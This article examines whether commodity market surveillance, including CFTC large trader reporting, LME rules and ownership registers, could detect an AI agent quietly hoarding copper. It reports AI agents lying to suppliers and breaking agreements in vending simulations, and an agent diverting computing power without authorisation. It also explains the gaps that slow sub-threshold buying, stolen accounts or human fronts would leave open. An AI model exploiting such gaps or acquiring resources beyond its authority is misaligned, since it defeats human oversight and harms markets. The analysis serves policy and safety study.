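# Could commodity market surveillance detect an AI system quietly accumulating physical resources?

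## Corners, squeezes and hoards: what market surveillance looks for

Commodity market surveillance is the routine monitoring of trade in metals, grain, fuel and other raw materials for signs that someone is rigging a price or breaking a trading rule. Exchanges do much of the daily monitoring, and government regulators oversee them. The US regulator is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the leading exchange for industrial metals such as copper and aluminium is the London Metal Exchange (LME). Customs services separately check goods crossing borders for unpaid duty and forbidden shipments.

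These bodies built their rules around human traders and the firms that employ them. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by itself over many steps, such as placing orders or making payments, could in principle also keep buying goods. This would be accumulation, which means building up ownership or control of a good over time, whatever the purpose. There is no known case of an AI system accumulating a large stock of physical goods for itself, so any estimate of whether existing surveillance would notice, and how soon, has to be based on the rules and on what happened when people tried it.

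### How copper changes hands

A cable factory that needs 100 tonnes of copper can buy it on the spot market, where it pays today's price, say $10,000 a tonne, and a merchant delivers the metal within days. (The figures in this example are invented, except the size of the LME contract.)

If the factory needs the copper in three months and fears the price will rise, it can buy futures contracts instead. A futures contract is a standard exchange-traded agreement to buy or sell a set amount of a good at a later date. The LME copper contract covers 25 tonnes, which traders call one lot, so the factory buys four. It is now "long" four lots, and whoever sold them is "short".

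Most holders never receive any metal because they make the opposite trade before the delivery date. The factory would sell its four lots, collect or pay the difference in price, and buy its copper from its usual supplier. But if it held the contract until the date, it would be entitled to real copper. On the LME the short delivers by handing over warrants, which are documents of title to specific lots of metal in exchange-approved warehouses. The new owner can leave the metal where it is, sell the warrant, or cancel the warrant and take the metal away. A warrant is live until it is cancelled for removal.

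The factory can also bypass the exchange and sign a contract with a smelter for 100 tonnes a month. Private contracts like this are called over-the-counter, or OTC. Copper contracts still generally take their price from the LME or from Comex, the New York metals market, according to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation*, a 1998 order against a Japanese trading house. A distorted exchange price therefore affects even buyers who have never traded futures.

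Deliverable supply is the amount of a good that meets a contract's terms and can reach the delivery point in time. Copper on a dock in Chile, for example, can't be delivered against a contract that falls due in Rotterdam within days. The CFTC's *Futures Glossary* also defines a narrower quantity, economically deliverable supply, which excludes goods that are unavailable for other reasons, such as Treasury bonds held by long-term investment funds. A hoard, meaning a stock that its holder keeps off the market and neither uses up nor resells, is unavailable in the same way. Each deliverable lot added to a hoard leaves less for traders who have promised delivery.

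### A corner in numbers

Suppose 100 lots of copper can reach the warehouses by a certain date. One trader already owns 60 of them and has bought futures that give a claim to 120 lots on that date.

The shorts owe 120 lots, and only 40 lots belong to anybody else. Once they have bought and delivered all 40, they still owe 80, and only the trader can release them from that obligation. The trader can sell them back their contracts, or sell them some of the 60 lots to deliver straight back, and can set the price in both cases.

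This is a corner, in which one holder controls so much of a good, and of the contracts to receive it, that others must deal on the holder's terms. The shorts are caught in a squeeze, a shortage of deliverable goods that forces sellers of futures to pay high prices to get out of their contracts. A squeeze can also happen by accident, because of a strike or a late ship.

The CFTC's description of its surveillance programme lists the questions its staff ask about markets that settle in physical goods, including whether the largest longs hold positions greater than the deliverable supply they do not already own. Here the position is 120 lots and that supply is 40, a ratio of three to one. Someone who could see the futures positions but not who owned the metal would compare 120 with the total deliverable supply of 100 and find a much milder problem.

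The trader's profit depends on the price at which it can later sell the copper. Suppose the trader paid $10,000 a tonne for everything and releases the shorts at $11,000. Eighty lots are 2,000 tonnes, so the gain is $2 million. But the shorts delivered the other 40 lots, and the trader now holds 100 lots, or 2,500 tonnes, in a market where the panic is over. If that copper sells for $9,500 a tonne, the trader loses $1.25 million on it and makes $750,000 overall, and if it sells for $9,200, the trader only breaks even.

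Traders call this last stage "burying the corpse", according to *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017). Real corners are harder because supply is seldom as fixed as in the example. Shorts will deliver if delivery costs them less than buying their way out, so a high price draws in goods from further away, and the cornerer must pay for every extra lot and later dump it. Pirrong cites the Leiter wheat corner of 1898 and BP's propane corner of 2004 as cases where the manipulator misjudged how much would be delivered. The risk has not deterred manipulators. Pirrong's earlier research documented 124 corners and squeezes in the United States between 1867 and 1921.

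Corners affect both prices and shipments. The price at the delivery point rises above prices elsewhere. The contract about to fall due rises above later ones, which produces or deepens backwardation (a higher price for immediate delivery than for later delivery). Goods also flow to the delivery point and then out again. During the American cotton corners of 1903 and 1909–10, English spinners shipped cotton from Liverpool to the United States, and it went straight back to England when each corner ended.

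The strangest sign of manipulation is a steep backwardation when warehouse stocks are high. Pirrong points out that in a competitive market, buyers pay extra for immediate delivery when stocks are low. A large premium alongside large stocks suggests that somebody owns the stocks and is refusing to sell them.

### What the law calls manipulation

US law has banned the manipulation of commodity futures since the 1920s without ever settling on a crisp definition of it. The working test comes from *In re Cox*, a 1987 CFTC decision. The CFTC applied it in the Sumitomo order, which concerned copper trading in 1995 and 1996 and which the company settled without admitting or denying the findings. The test has four elements:

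1. The accused had the ability to influence market prices.
2. The accused specifically intended to do so.
3. Artificial prices existed.
4. The accused caused an artificial price.

Federal courts give the same list, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois did in *In Re Soybean Futures Litigation* (1995).

Sumitomo's ability to influence prices was easy to show, since the company held massive futures positions and at times nearly every LME copper warrant, and kept the metal back until prices rose. The CFTC called intent the "sine qua non of manipulation", and found that the positions had no basis in the company's legitimate commercial needs and were expressly meant to raise prices. The lack of commercial need also helped establish the third element, an artificial price. A price is artificial when something other than legitimate supply and demand has affected it, and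 the CFTC held that positions of this kind were not legitimate. Causation required only that Sumitomo's conduct be a substantial cause, and LME prices had risen sharply as the company's stocks grew.

Regulators have struggled to meet this test in contested cases. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) quotes Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, saying that the agency had won only one manipulation prosecution in 35 years, a count that apparently excludes settlements such as Sumitomo's. Congress responded in 2010 by giving the agency broader powers, and the CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) then opened a second route. Rule 180.1 covers fraud and fraud-based manipulation. A trader can violate it through recklessness, and the CFTC need not show any effect on prices. Rule 180.2 keeps the four-part test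 for price manipulation, for which recklessness is not enough, according to a commentary on vLex.

Anti-fraud rules do little about quiet buying. The CFTC wrote that silence is not deceptive unless the trader already has a duty to disclose, and that a trader may lawfully keep quiet about market conditions when making a deal. So a buyer does not break Rule 180.1 merely by keeping quiet about a growing stockpile of copper. Lying to the CFTC about a material fact is illegal whatever the copper is for. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* reports that Pirrong had objected to the fraud approach for a different reason. He argued that a fraud-based standard fits many manipulations badly because they work through market power and involve no deceit.

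The LME's *Policy Relating to Position Management Arrangements* states that a dominant position is "not abusive per se" and that the exchange does not seek to prevent such positions. The exchange looks at whether the way the holder manages the position has an undue influence on the market. Doing nothing can count, because the policy treats withholding liquidity as a form of management. The policy requires no finding about motive, so it is wider than the American offence in one respect, since it can cover a holder who keeps warrants with no thought of the price. *LME acts to shield aluminum market from huge Mercuria bet* describes one trader holding more than 90% of the aluminium on live warrant while the market stayed calm, because the exchange required the trader to lend its position at a capped price.

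### Why a hoarder is a different animal

A cornerer must eventually sell to make a profit, so the commodity is withheld only temporarily. In *United States v. Patten* (1913), a case about a cotton corner, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a definition of cornering as gaining control of all or most of a commodity in order to raise its price artificially, and withholding it from sale "for a limited time".

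A hoarder wants the goods themselves, so while it is still buying it gains from a low, calm price and has every reason to avoid a squeeze. If a buyer owns the same 60 lots as the trader in the example and hopes to add another 1,000, or 25,000 tonnes, a price rise of $500 a tonne would add $12.5 million to its bill. The hoarder also doesn't have the problem of selling the stock afterwards, because it means to keep it and pay for storage, insurance and the interest on the money tied up.

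This buyer could meet the first element of the four-part test, because a big enough hoard gives its owner the ability to move prices, whether or not the owner ever uses it. But the case fails on intent. An appeals court that the CFTC quoted against Sumitomo said the conduct "must be calculated to produce a price distortion". A patient hoarder tries to avoid raising the price, because it wants to own copper and a higher price would let it buy less.

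The third element probably fails too. Steady buying will raise the price somewhat, but Pirrong distinguishes moving a price from distorting it, and a buyer who pays the going rate and keeps the goods is adding ordinary demand. If the price isn't artificial, the fourth element fails as well.

The first of two counterarguments is that the CFTC gave weight to commercial need. It treated Sumitomo's lack of any real use for the copper as evidence both of bad intent and that the price was artificial. An AI agent filling warehouses with metal that no factory had ordered would struggle to name a commercial need. This is a fair point, and no authority cited here settles whether buying in order to store is a legitimate factor in a price. But the Sumitomo findings rested on much more than this. The company's trader had discussed with a partner how to push prices up, and the two had planned to sell at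 the top. A true hoarder would leave no evidence of that kind because it would have no such plan.

The second argument is that people intend what they can plainly foresee. In *Patten* the U.S. Supreme Court held that conspirators must answer for the "necessary and direct consequences of their acts", even where the indictment alleges no specific intent to restrain trade. But *Patten* was an antitrust case about several people who had agreed to run a corner, and a lone buyer has no such agreement. Ledgerwood, Keyte and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Intersection of Market Manipulation Law and Monopolization Under the Sherman Act* that antitrust law has long allowed a single firm to reduce supply, even where the same conduct might worry a manipulation regulator. Manipulation law has not settled whether foreseeing an effect amounts to intending it. Pirrong mentions litigation against aluminium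 warehouse owners who allegedly slowed the release of metal to earn more rent. The owners argued that any effect on futures prices was not their purpose, and Pirrong leaves the dispute unresolved.

A hoarder is harder to detect if it accumulates slowly. One that stood for delivery on 120 lots in a single month would cause the same squeeze as a cornerer and set off the same alarms, whatever a lawyer could later prove about motive. Taking ten lots a month would look quite different, because ten is a small claim against the 40 lots in other hands.

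The price pattern would also differ, though this is inference, since no one has published a price record of a hoard by an AI system. If the hoarder removes copper from the warehouses, stocks fall and some backwardation may follow, as in an ordinary shortage. If the hoarder leaves the copper on live warrant and refuses to lend or sell it, backwardation could occur while warehouses are full, which is the pattern that reveals corners.

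American law contains a rule against hoarding itself. The U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* (2018) forbids anyone to accumulate designated materials beyond the reasonable demands of business, personal or home consumption, or for resale above prevailing market prices. The first prohibition depends on quantity and need, so a hoarder could break it without trying to influence the price. The rule applies only to materials that the President has designated as scarce or threatened by accumulation.

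### Four steps from purchase to response

Detecting an accumulation takes more than one act, and different people perform the different parts. Four things have to happen:

1. Someone records the purchase.
2. Someone ties it to one holder, together with that holder's other purchases.
3. Someone judges the total abnormal.
4. Someone with the power to do so acts.

The CFTC's programme follows this order. On the morning after each trading day, exchanges send it the positions of each clearing member, a firm that settles trades with the clearing house. These figures do not identify the beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately owns or controls an account, company or stock of goods. To identify the owner, the agency relies on its large trader reports, which name the holder of every futures position above a set size. With only the clearing member data, surveillance could complete step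 one but not the later steps.

Neither of these steps depends on motive. A warrant held by a hoarder looks the same as one held by a cable maker, and a reporting threshold applies to both at the same size. Motive and price first matter at the third step. The CFTC describes the primary mission of its surveillance as identifying situations that could pose a threat of manipulation. In physical markets, its staff therefore ask whether the longs are likely to demand delivery, whether the shorts can deliver, and whether the futures price still matches the cash price as the contract nears expiry. The answers may all be reassuring even while someone is slowly building up a hoard.

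Intervention usually begins with a phone call from CFTC or exchange staff, who may want to understand a trader's position, confirm its size or pass on the regulator's concern. The CFTC customarily gives the exchange the first chance to fix a problem before using its own emergency powers, which allow it to limit positions, force liquidation or close a market. By its own count, it has used those powers four times in its history. A hoarder who truthfully told staff that they planned to keep the copper would not have admitted to anything prohibited under the four-part test. Any order to lend or sell the copper would then have to rest on the exchange's rules or on emergency powers, neither of which requires proof of an offence.

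## How an AI system could buy goods, and whose name the records would show

The simplest explanation for an AI system buying copper and keeping it would be that somebody had told it to. A more contested explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same few intermediate goals, including acquiring resources.

### Why an AI system might accumulate anything

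The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Nearly any goal, from winning at chess to curing a disease, is easier to reach with more energy, materials, computing power or money. A system that is good at choosing actions that serve its goal would work this out, and would acquire resources unless its designers had given it some reason not to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which lists resource acquisition, self-preservation and a few other means that would serve most goals. Neither version depends on the system being greedy or hostile.

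In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain kinds of symmetry, most goals make it optimal to keep more options open. They represent the world as a set of states that an agent moves between, and define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals. In an invented example, an agent stands at a fork where the left path leads to one final outcome and the right path leads to a junction with a choice of three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the agent's goal ranks highest, the right path is best for three goals out of four. Having money resembles standing at the junction because it keeps several outcomes available, whereas being shut down leaves only one, like the left path.

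Taken literally, though, this argument is a reason to hold money rather than metal. With $1 million, an agent could buy 100 tonnes of copper at $10,000 a tonne, buy a rack of chips, or pay several people's wages. Copper can only be used or resold, and storing it costs money. An agent that only wanted to keep its options open would hold cash and buy copper when it needed some. It would need a further reason to hoard copper, such as a large building project, or an expectation that copper will be scarce later or that nobody will sell to it.

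In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Gallow found that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and allow more choices later, but found no comparable lean towards acquiring resources as such.

The 2021 theorems describe perfect pursuit of a goal, but trained systems pursue goals imperfectly, if they have stable goals at all, and developers do not pick those goals at random. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to some decision procedures that are less than optimal, but Turner has warned against treating the theorems as a forecast about trained systems.

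So the theory is a reason to look for accumulation, but it doesn't show how likely that is. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is about as tentative. *Project Vend*, its June 2025 report on an AI shopkeeper, says that in the longer term more intelligent and autonomous AIs "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight".

### Three ways the buying could start

In the most ordinary case, the agent's owner, such as a trading house or a government, tells it to buy 25,000 tonnes of copper over two years and store it. The agent contributes only cheap labour that can continue for a long time, and its own goals, if it has any, are irrelevant. Somebody who works for the owner knows the plan, and a regulator can question that person.

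An agent can also overreach on a permitted task. A manufacturer might ask an agent to make sure the factory never runs out of copper, and it might buy ten years' supply. The account, the money and the authority to trade are all genuine, and only the amount is wrong. The manufacturer has good reason to watch its own money, so its accounts department might well notice the purchase before any exchange did.

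In the third case, an agent buys without anyone's consent, using funds or accounts that nobody gave it for that purpose. The nearest reported event did not involve goods. According to a technical report on ROME, an agent model from a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the model diverted computing power during training to a use nobody had asked for. An agent buying without consent would have no owner checking what it spent. It would also have no legitimate account of its own, so identity checks matter more here than in the other two cases.

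### What agents have done with money and stock

Most of the public evidence on how AI agents handle money and supplies comes from tests in which they run vending machines. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, built a simulation in which a language model orders products, sets prices and pays daily fees. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a best run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well and ordered sensibly from suppliers. In its shortest run, the same model failed to stock the machine and looked for a support team that did not exist. It then declared the business closed and, when the daily fees continued, sent an emergency email about unauthorised charges.

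Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the idea with a real fridge. For about a month in spring 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge. Its independence was limited because its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it. Andon Labs staff also did the physical work for an hourly fee. The agent's instructions were not to order far more than the storeroom's capacity of about 30 of each product.

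One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and requests for metal objects multiplied. Claudius quoted prices without checking costs. According to Anthropic, the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes that it would sell for less than it had paid. Claudius accumulated the metal because it was too eager to help customers.

Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and check suppliers' prices in a web browser. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. The business expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and losing weeks largely disappeared. The designers still withheld a payment interface so that the agent would always check with a human before buying.

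During that phase, an engineer also asked to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total, with the two sides to settle any difference from the January price. Neither agent saw a problem. Another member of staff then told them that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the deal. The contract was caught only because that colleague happened to know an obscure law.

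Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* were less protective when they tested a similar machine in their newsroom. The agent started with $1,000 and, Futurism reported, ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish.

Andon Labs has since opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna sources products, sets prices and hires staff. The shop reportedly has $100,000 in backing and a three-year lease (Resident, *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules*, 2026). The company also opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026). The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". This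 was mild overreach, and the people who had to store the goods noticed it almost at once.

Newer models do much better in simulation but behave worse. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a revised test that lasts a simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries, and scores a model on its final bank balance. In a competitive version in the summer of 2026, three models ran rival machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It did this partly by pretending to join price-fixing agreements and then undercutting them. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) counts 11 broken agreements and adds that the model lied to suppliers. In an earlier round, Andon Labs told models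 to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, so the dishonesty may partly reflect the assignment. The dishonesty still matters for surveillance, because much of it depends on buyers answering truthfully.

AI agents are still uneven at managing stock. In *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark from October, agents supply a network of machines from a shared warehouse, with a paid site visit for every restock. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple rule-based program.

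However, poor shopkeeping is weak evidence that an agent could not build a hoard. A shopkeeper must guess what customers want, price it and sell it before it spoils. A hoarder needs money, a willing seller and storage, and buying ten lots a month takes no intelligence. These experiments differ from a copper hoard mainly in scale and access. A single 25-tonne LME lot would cost $250,000 at $10,000 a tonne, more than twice Andon Market's reported budget. In every one of these experiments, people supplied the money and the accounts and moved the goods.

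### The name on the account

Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and carries a message signed "Luna, Owner". But the founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. The two full-time workers whom Luna hired are formally employees of Andon Labs, according to Fortune (2026). An official who looked up the shop would therefore find the names of Andon Labs and the two founders.

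An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, make a contract or be sued in its own name. Every purchase record therefore identifies the buyer as a person, a company, a broker acting for a client, or a cryptocurrency wallet, which is an address on a public ledger that may have no name attached. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law is loose enough to let software control a company in practice. Other lawyers dispute this, but even if he is right, the record would show the company's name.

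How much a name reveals depends on who had to check it. American futures brokers must verify each customer's identity, which for an individual means a name, date of birth, address and identification number. Since 2018, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that combats money laundering, has also required brokers and banks to identify every individual who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. These rules have no category for software. If an AI agent made every decision at a company, the form would still list a human manager, and a broker reading it would have no reason to suspect anything unusual.

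The check works quite well when an owner has told an agent to run a company, because the form names a manager whom a regulator can telephone. It also helps when an agent oversteps its instructions, because its employer is a customer on file. It is most useful against an agent acting on its own, which could not truthfully complete the form. Such an agent could trade only through an account that some person or firm had already opened, or through a person willing to front for it. The records would name a victim in the first case and an accomplice in the second. Either might eventually lead investigators to the agent, but the records would not show that an AI system was involved.

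FinCEN's rule covers banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and futures brokers. A merchant who sells copper by the truckload is not on the list.

A company that trades derivatives usually has a legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code unique to that entity worldwide. Governments backed the system after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators could not quickly work out which firms had dealt with Lehman Brothers. An LEI record gives the entity's official name, address and registration number, along with its direct and ultimate parent companies. US rules require the codes in reports of swaps, which are privately negotiated derivatives. If two subsidiaries of the same group buy copper contracts, a regulator can use the parent data to connect them.

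The LEI system counts a company as a "parent" only if it consolidates the subsidiary in its accounts, so the chain generally ends at the top company and does not identify the people who own it. An entity may also report no parent and give a reason, such as ownership by private individuals. An LEI identifies which company traded but does not show whether a person or a program made the decision.

Ownership registers are supposed to identify the people behind companies. The United States adopted one late, through the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. A beneficial owner was anyone who owned at least 25% of a company or exercised substantial control over it. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to report to a database that authorities could consult but the public could not. Lawsuits delayed the scheme, and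 in March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted all companies formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there must still report, but they need not name American owners. In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Act as constitutional, and the exemption was still in force at the end of that year.

Brokers and banks still have to make their checks, but the exemption removed the central place where an official could look up an unfamiliar company without knowing which bank it used. This loss matters for a hoard of physical goods because a private buyer may never open a futures account, and the warehouse receipt may name a company whose owners no American authority can identify without a subpoena.

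Company ownership registers elsewhere are more complete, but they vary. Britain publishes the names of people with significant control over its companies. The European Union had open registers until November 2022, when its highest court ruled that unrestricted public access breached the right to privacy. People now generally have to show a legitimate interest to get access. The London Metal Exchange (LME) has its own rules for finding out who its members' clients are.

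### Who answers for the agent's trades

US commodities law can hold somebody responsible for what an AI agent does even if the agent is not a legal person. The Commodity Exchange Act treats the act of any "official, agent, or other person" working for a company, within the scope of the job, as the company's own act, even if the company did not know about it. If a trader breaks the rules on a firm's behalf, both the trader and the firm are liable.

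"Agent" in that sentence has its legal meaning, a person who acts for another, and software does not fit that definition neatly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the common law, says that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. The program is probably better analyzed as a tool, with its user as the one acting. Whether the program is treated as an agent or a tool, the trades belong to the user. CFTC staff took a similar position in a December 2024 advisory, reminding regulated firms that their existing duties apply whether or not they use AI.

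According to official remarks published by the CFTC, the Act's bans on fraud and manipulation apply to "any person" who takes part in the market, registered or not, including an unincorporated association. A federal court in California had reached that conclusion in 2023 about Ooki DAO, a group that ran a trading platform through software and the votes of token holders. The court treated the group as a person that could break the law, even though it had no corporate form or head office.

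Intent is harder to attribute than conduct. An owner who told an agent only to secure a supply of copper may not have intended to move the price. Yavar Bathaee argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that legal tests built on intent fail when a program reaches decisions in ways its users can neither foresee nor explain. Recklessness is easier to show against an owner who ignored obvious warnings, but it is enough only under the anti-fraud rule, and buying quietly does not necessarily break that rule.

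The Act's rule on agents assumes that an agent works for someone, so it probably does not cover an AI agent that acts without anyone's consent. If the agent used a stolen account, it was not acting for the account's owner. Its developer might be liable on some other ground, such as negligence.

### The CFTC's forum of October 2026

These questions reached the CFTC's agenda in September 2026, when the agency announced a series of public roundtables. The first, on "artificial intelligence and agentic finance" (finance in which AI agents carry out transactions), was set for 28 October. The agency had set up an Innovation Task Force in March, and in May its chairman, Michael Selig, said that it might introduce regulations on the use of AI by exchanges and other regulated entities (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*).

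The agenda had two sessions. The first covered how what the agency calls "Super Intelligence" might change trading, price formation, risk management and oversight in derivatives markets. The second covered agents that carry out transactions for market participants. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) describes the issue as whether and how the agency's framework would apply to such transactions. The agenda proposed no new rule or policy change. The speakers came mostly from technology and trading companies, including the founders of the trading firm Architect and of Ornn and Liquid Compute, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026).

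In the keynote, Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that earns income from Ether, a cryptocurrency, and spends it on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he used it to ask whether the developer of such a program must register with the agency, who is responsible for what the program does, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. He said today's rules are based on the assumption that a regulator can identify each trader and that trader's role in the market. Agents complicate this because they can hold assets and trade for their users.

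Selig also warned that agents built on similar models might trade in similar ways, and that their speed could make surveillance harder. The first warning matters more for accumulation, since a patient buyer doesn't need speed. If a thousand agents working for a thousand owners all decided to stock up on copper in the same month, the effect on the market could resemble one buyer hoarding, while the ownership records would correctly show a thousand small buyers.

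The forum does not seem to have settled any of this. Law360's article *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig promised a "grounded" approach mindful of the risks and asked the industry for its views. The same month, he described how the agency uses AI and is building it to police markets, according to Law360's article *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

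In 2015 the CFTC proposed registering more firms that traded by algorithm and giving officials easier access to their source code. The industry objected strongly, and in 2020 the agency withdrew the plan in favour of general principles for exchanges.

### Giving agents an identity of their own

One response to Selig's question about the customer behind a trade is to require identifiers for AI agents, as Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each identifier would attach to a particular running copy of an AI system, so that anyone dealing with it could see what it was and find out who was responsible if something went wrong.

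Tobin South and colleagues describe a scheme in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) that builds on the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. It uses three digital credentials. One identifies the human user, one identifies the agent, and the third records what the user has authorised the agent to do and within what limits. A metal merchant who received an order could check all three before shipping. If the agent had permission to spend $50,000 on cable, an order for $5 million of copper would fail the check. This would prevent a good deal of overreach, provided that the owner had set sensible limits.

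Companies have started to build products that identify who is behind autonomous software. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, joined the advisory council of one such startup, Known, in November 2026, according to *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler to Advise AI Startup* (Demenchuk, 2026).

Financial markets already use cruder labels for automated trading. CME Group, the largest American futures exchange operator, requires electronic orders to carry a tag that says whether a person or an automated system sent them. European transaction reports have a field for the algorithm that made an investment decision inside the reporting firm. These examples show that machine-readable labels are practical where one exchange or regulator can refuse an order or report that lacks them. The labels may reveal little, however, because automated trading is so common that CME's tag would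 not make a slow buyer of copper stand out.

Outside exchanges, an identifier works only if sellers insist on it. An agent acting without consent has no authorisation to present, so a ban on selling to unidentified agents would hinder it, but a voluntary scheme would not. Even a ban would be hard to enforce against an agent that poses as a person, since the seller must first realise that the buyer is software. An agent could also use stolen credentials, because the check confirms only that a credential is valid, not who is using it.

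Identifiers also don't show how much an agent has bought in total. Suppose an agent with valid credentials buys 500 tonnes of copper from each of 20 merchants. Every merchant can verify the agent and its owner, but each has a record of only 500 tonnes. Someone would have to combine all 20 records to find the total of 10,000 tonnes, and none of these proposals by itself gives anyone that job.

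## Daily position reports in US futures markets

Every business day, brokers in US futures markets tell the CFTC what their largest customers hold, and its staff add together the accounts that belong to the same owner. The CFTC calls this large trader reporting system the heart of its surveillance programme. A hoarder buying through US futures would probably appear in it within days of starting to buy large amounts. But the system counts only contracts, so it could miss physical goods bought any other way.

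### Following one position

An invented company, Northgate Storage, tells its AI agent to buy 25,000 tonnes of copper using Comex futures. One copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, or about 11.3 tonnes, so the agent needs roughly 2,200 contracts. It buys 60 December contracts on Monday and 70 more on Tuesday.

On Monday night Northgate's position is still hidden in the exchange's total for all customers of Northgate's clearing member. In a published CFTC example, the customers of an imaginary "Firm A" have bought a total of 2,450 corn contracts. One trader might hold them all, or hundreds might share them, and any of these traders could also have contracts at another firm.

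Tuesday's purchases take Northgate past 100 contracts, the reporting level for copper, so the broker must include Northgate's position in the file that reaches the CFTC the next morning. Once a trader reaches the level in any single delivery month, the broker reports all the trader's positions in that commodity. If the agent also had 15 contracts for March, the file would show those too.

The file also covers options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell a futures contract at a set price. An option usually gains or loses less than the contract when the price moves, so the CFTC counts it as a fraction of a contract. In the CFTC's example, "ABC Corp." has bought 1,115 corn futures and holds options equivalent to another 410 bought and 20 sold, for a net total of 1,505 bought. "Doe Arbitrage" has sold 986 futures, but its options offset all but 12 of them. Without the conversion,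 Doe would look like one of the largest sellers in the market.

The broker must also file Form 102A, which identifies a newly reportable account. The CFTC can then require Northgate to complete the longer Form 40. Together, the forms show who owns the account, who controls the trading, what business the owner is in and whether the futures protect it against price changes in goods it deals in. Northgate would presumably name the manager who supervises the agent, though that person might not be able to explain why the agent bought what it did.

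A rule adopted in 2013 added a reporting trigger based on trading volume, set at 50 contracts in one product on one exchange in a single day (Government Publishing Office [GPO], 2014). On that wording, Northgate's 60 contracts would make its account reportable on Monday, before its position reached 100. CFTC staff have since given firms relief from parts of the rule, so in practice the identification might come later.

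### Joining the accounts

Suppose Northgate later holds 700 December contracts and a subsidiary holds 500 at a different broker. Neither broker knows about the other account. The forms ask whether an account is related to any other through ownership or control, and CFTC staff use the answers to treat the two as a single trader with 1,200 contracts. The rules on position limits also count accounts together if the same person controls them or, with some exceptions, owns 10% or more of each.

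The CFTC checks the brokers' files against the exchange's totals. If the positions of a firm's large traders add up to more than the firm's whole position, something is wrong. The CFTC also inquires when a firm has a position many times the reporting level but lists few or no large traders. These checks are good at catching bad filings by brokers, but less useful against a customer that gives its brokers false information about who controls it, because every contract would still be counted correctly, but under the wrong owner.

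The CFTC can issue a special call, which requires a named trader or firm to hand over position or trading data. This helps only if someone is already suspicious. The agency says it does not use special calls often, but finds them useful when a trader deals through several firms and the ordinary reports may be incomplete.

CFTC chairman Michael Selig's warning about similar agents raised the possibility that separate accounts might use similar software. The CFTC would have grounds to combine such accounts only if someone controlled them all or their owners had agreed to act together.

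### Reporting levels and limits

Hedge Fund Law Blog's *CFTC Regulation 15.03* reprints the reporting levels of 250 contracts for corn and 150 each for soybeans and wheat. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, gives 100 for copper and 350 for crude oil. As of its May 2025 check, the site listed no amendment to the rule since July 2006.

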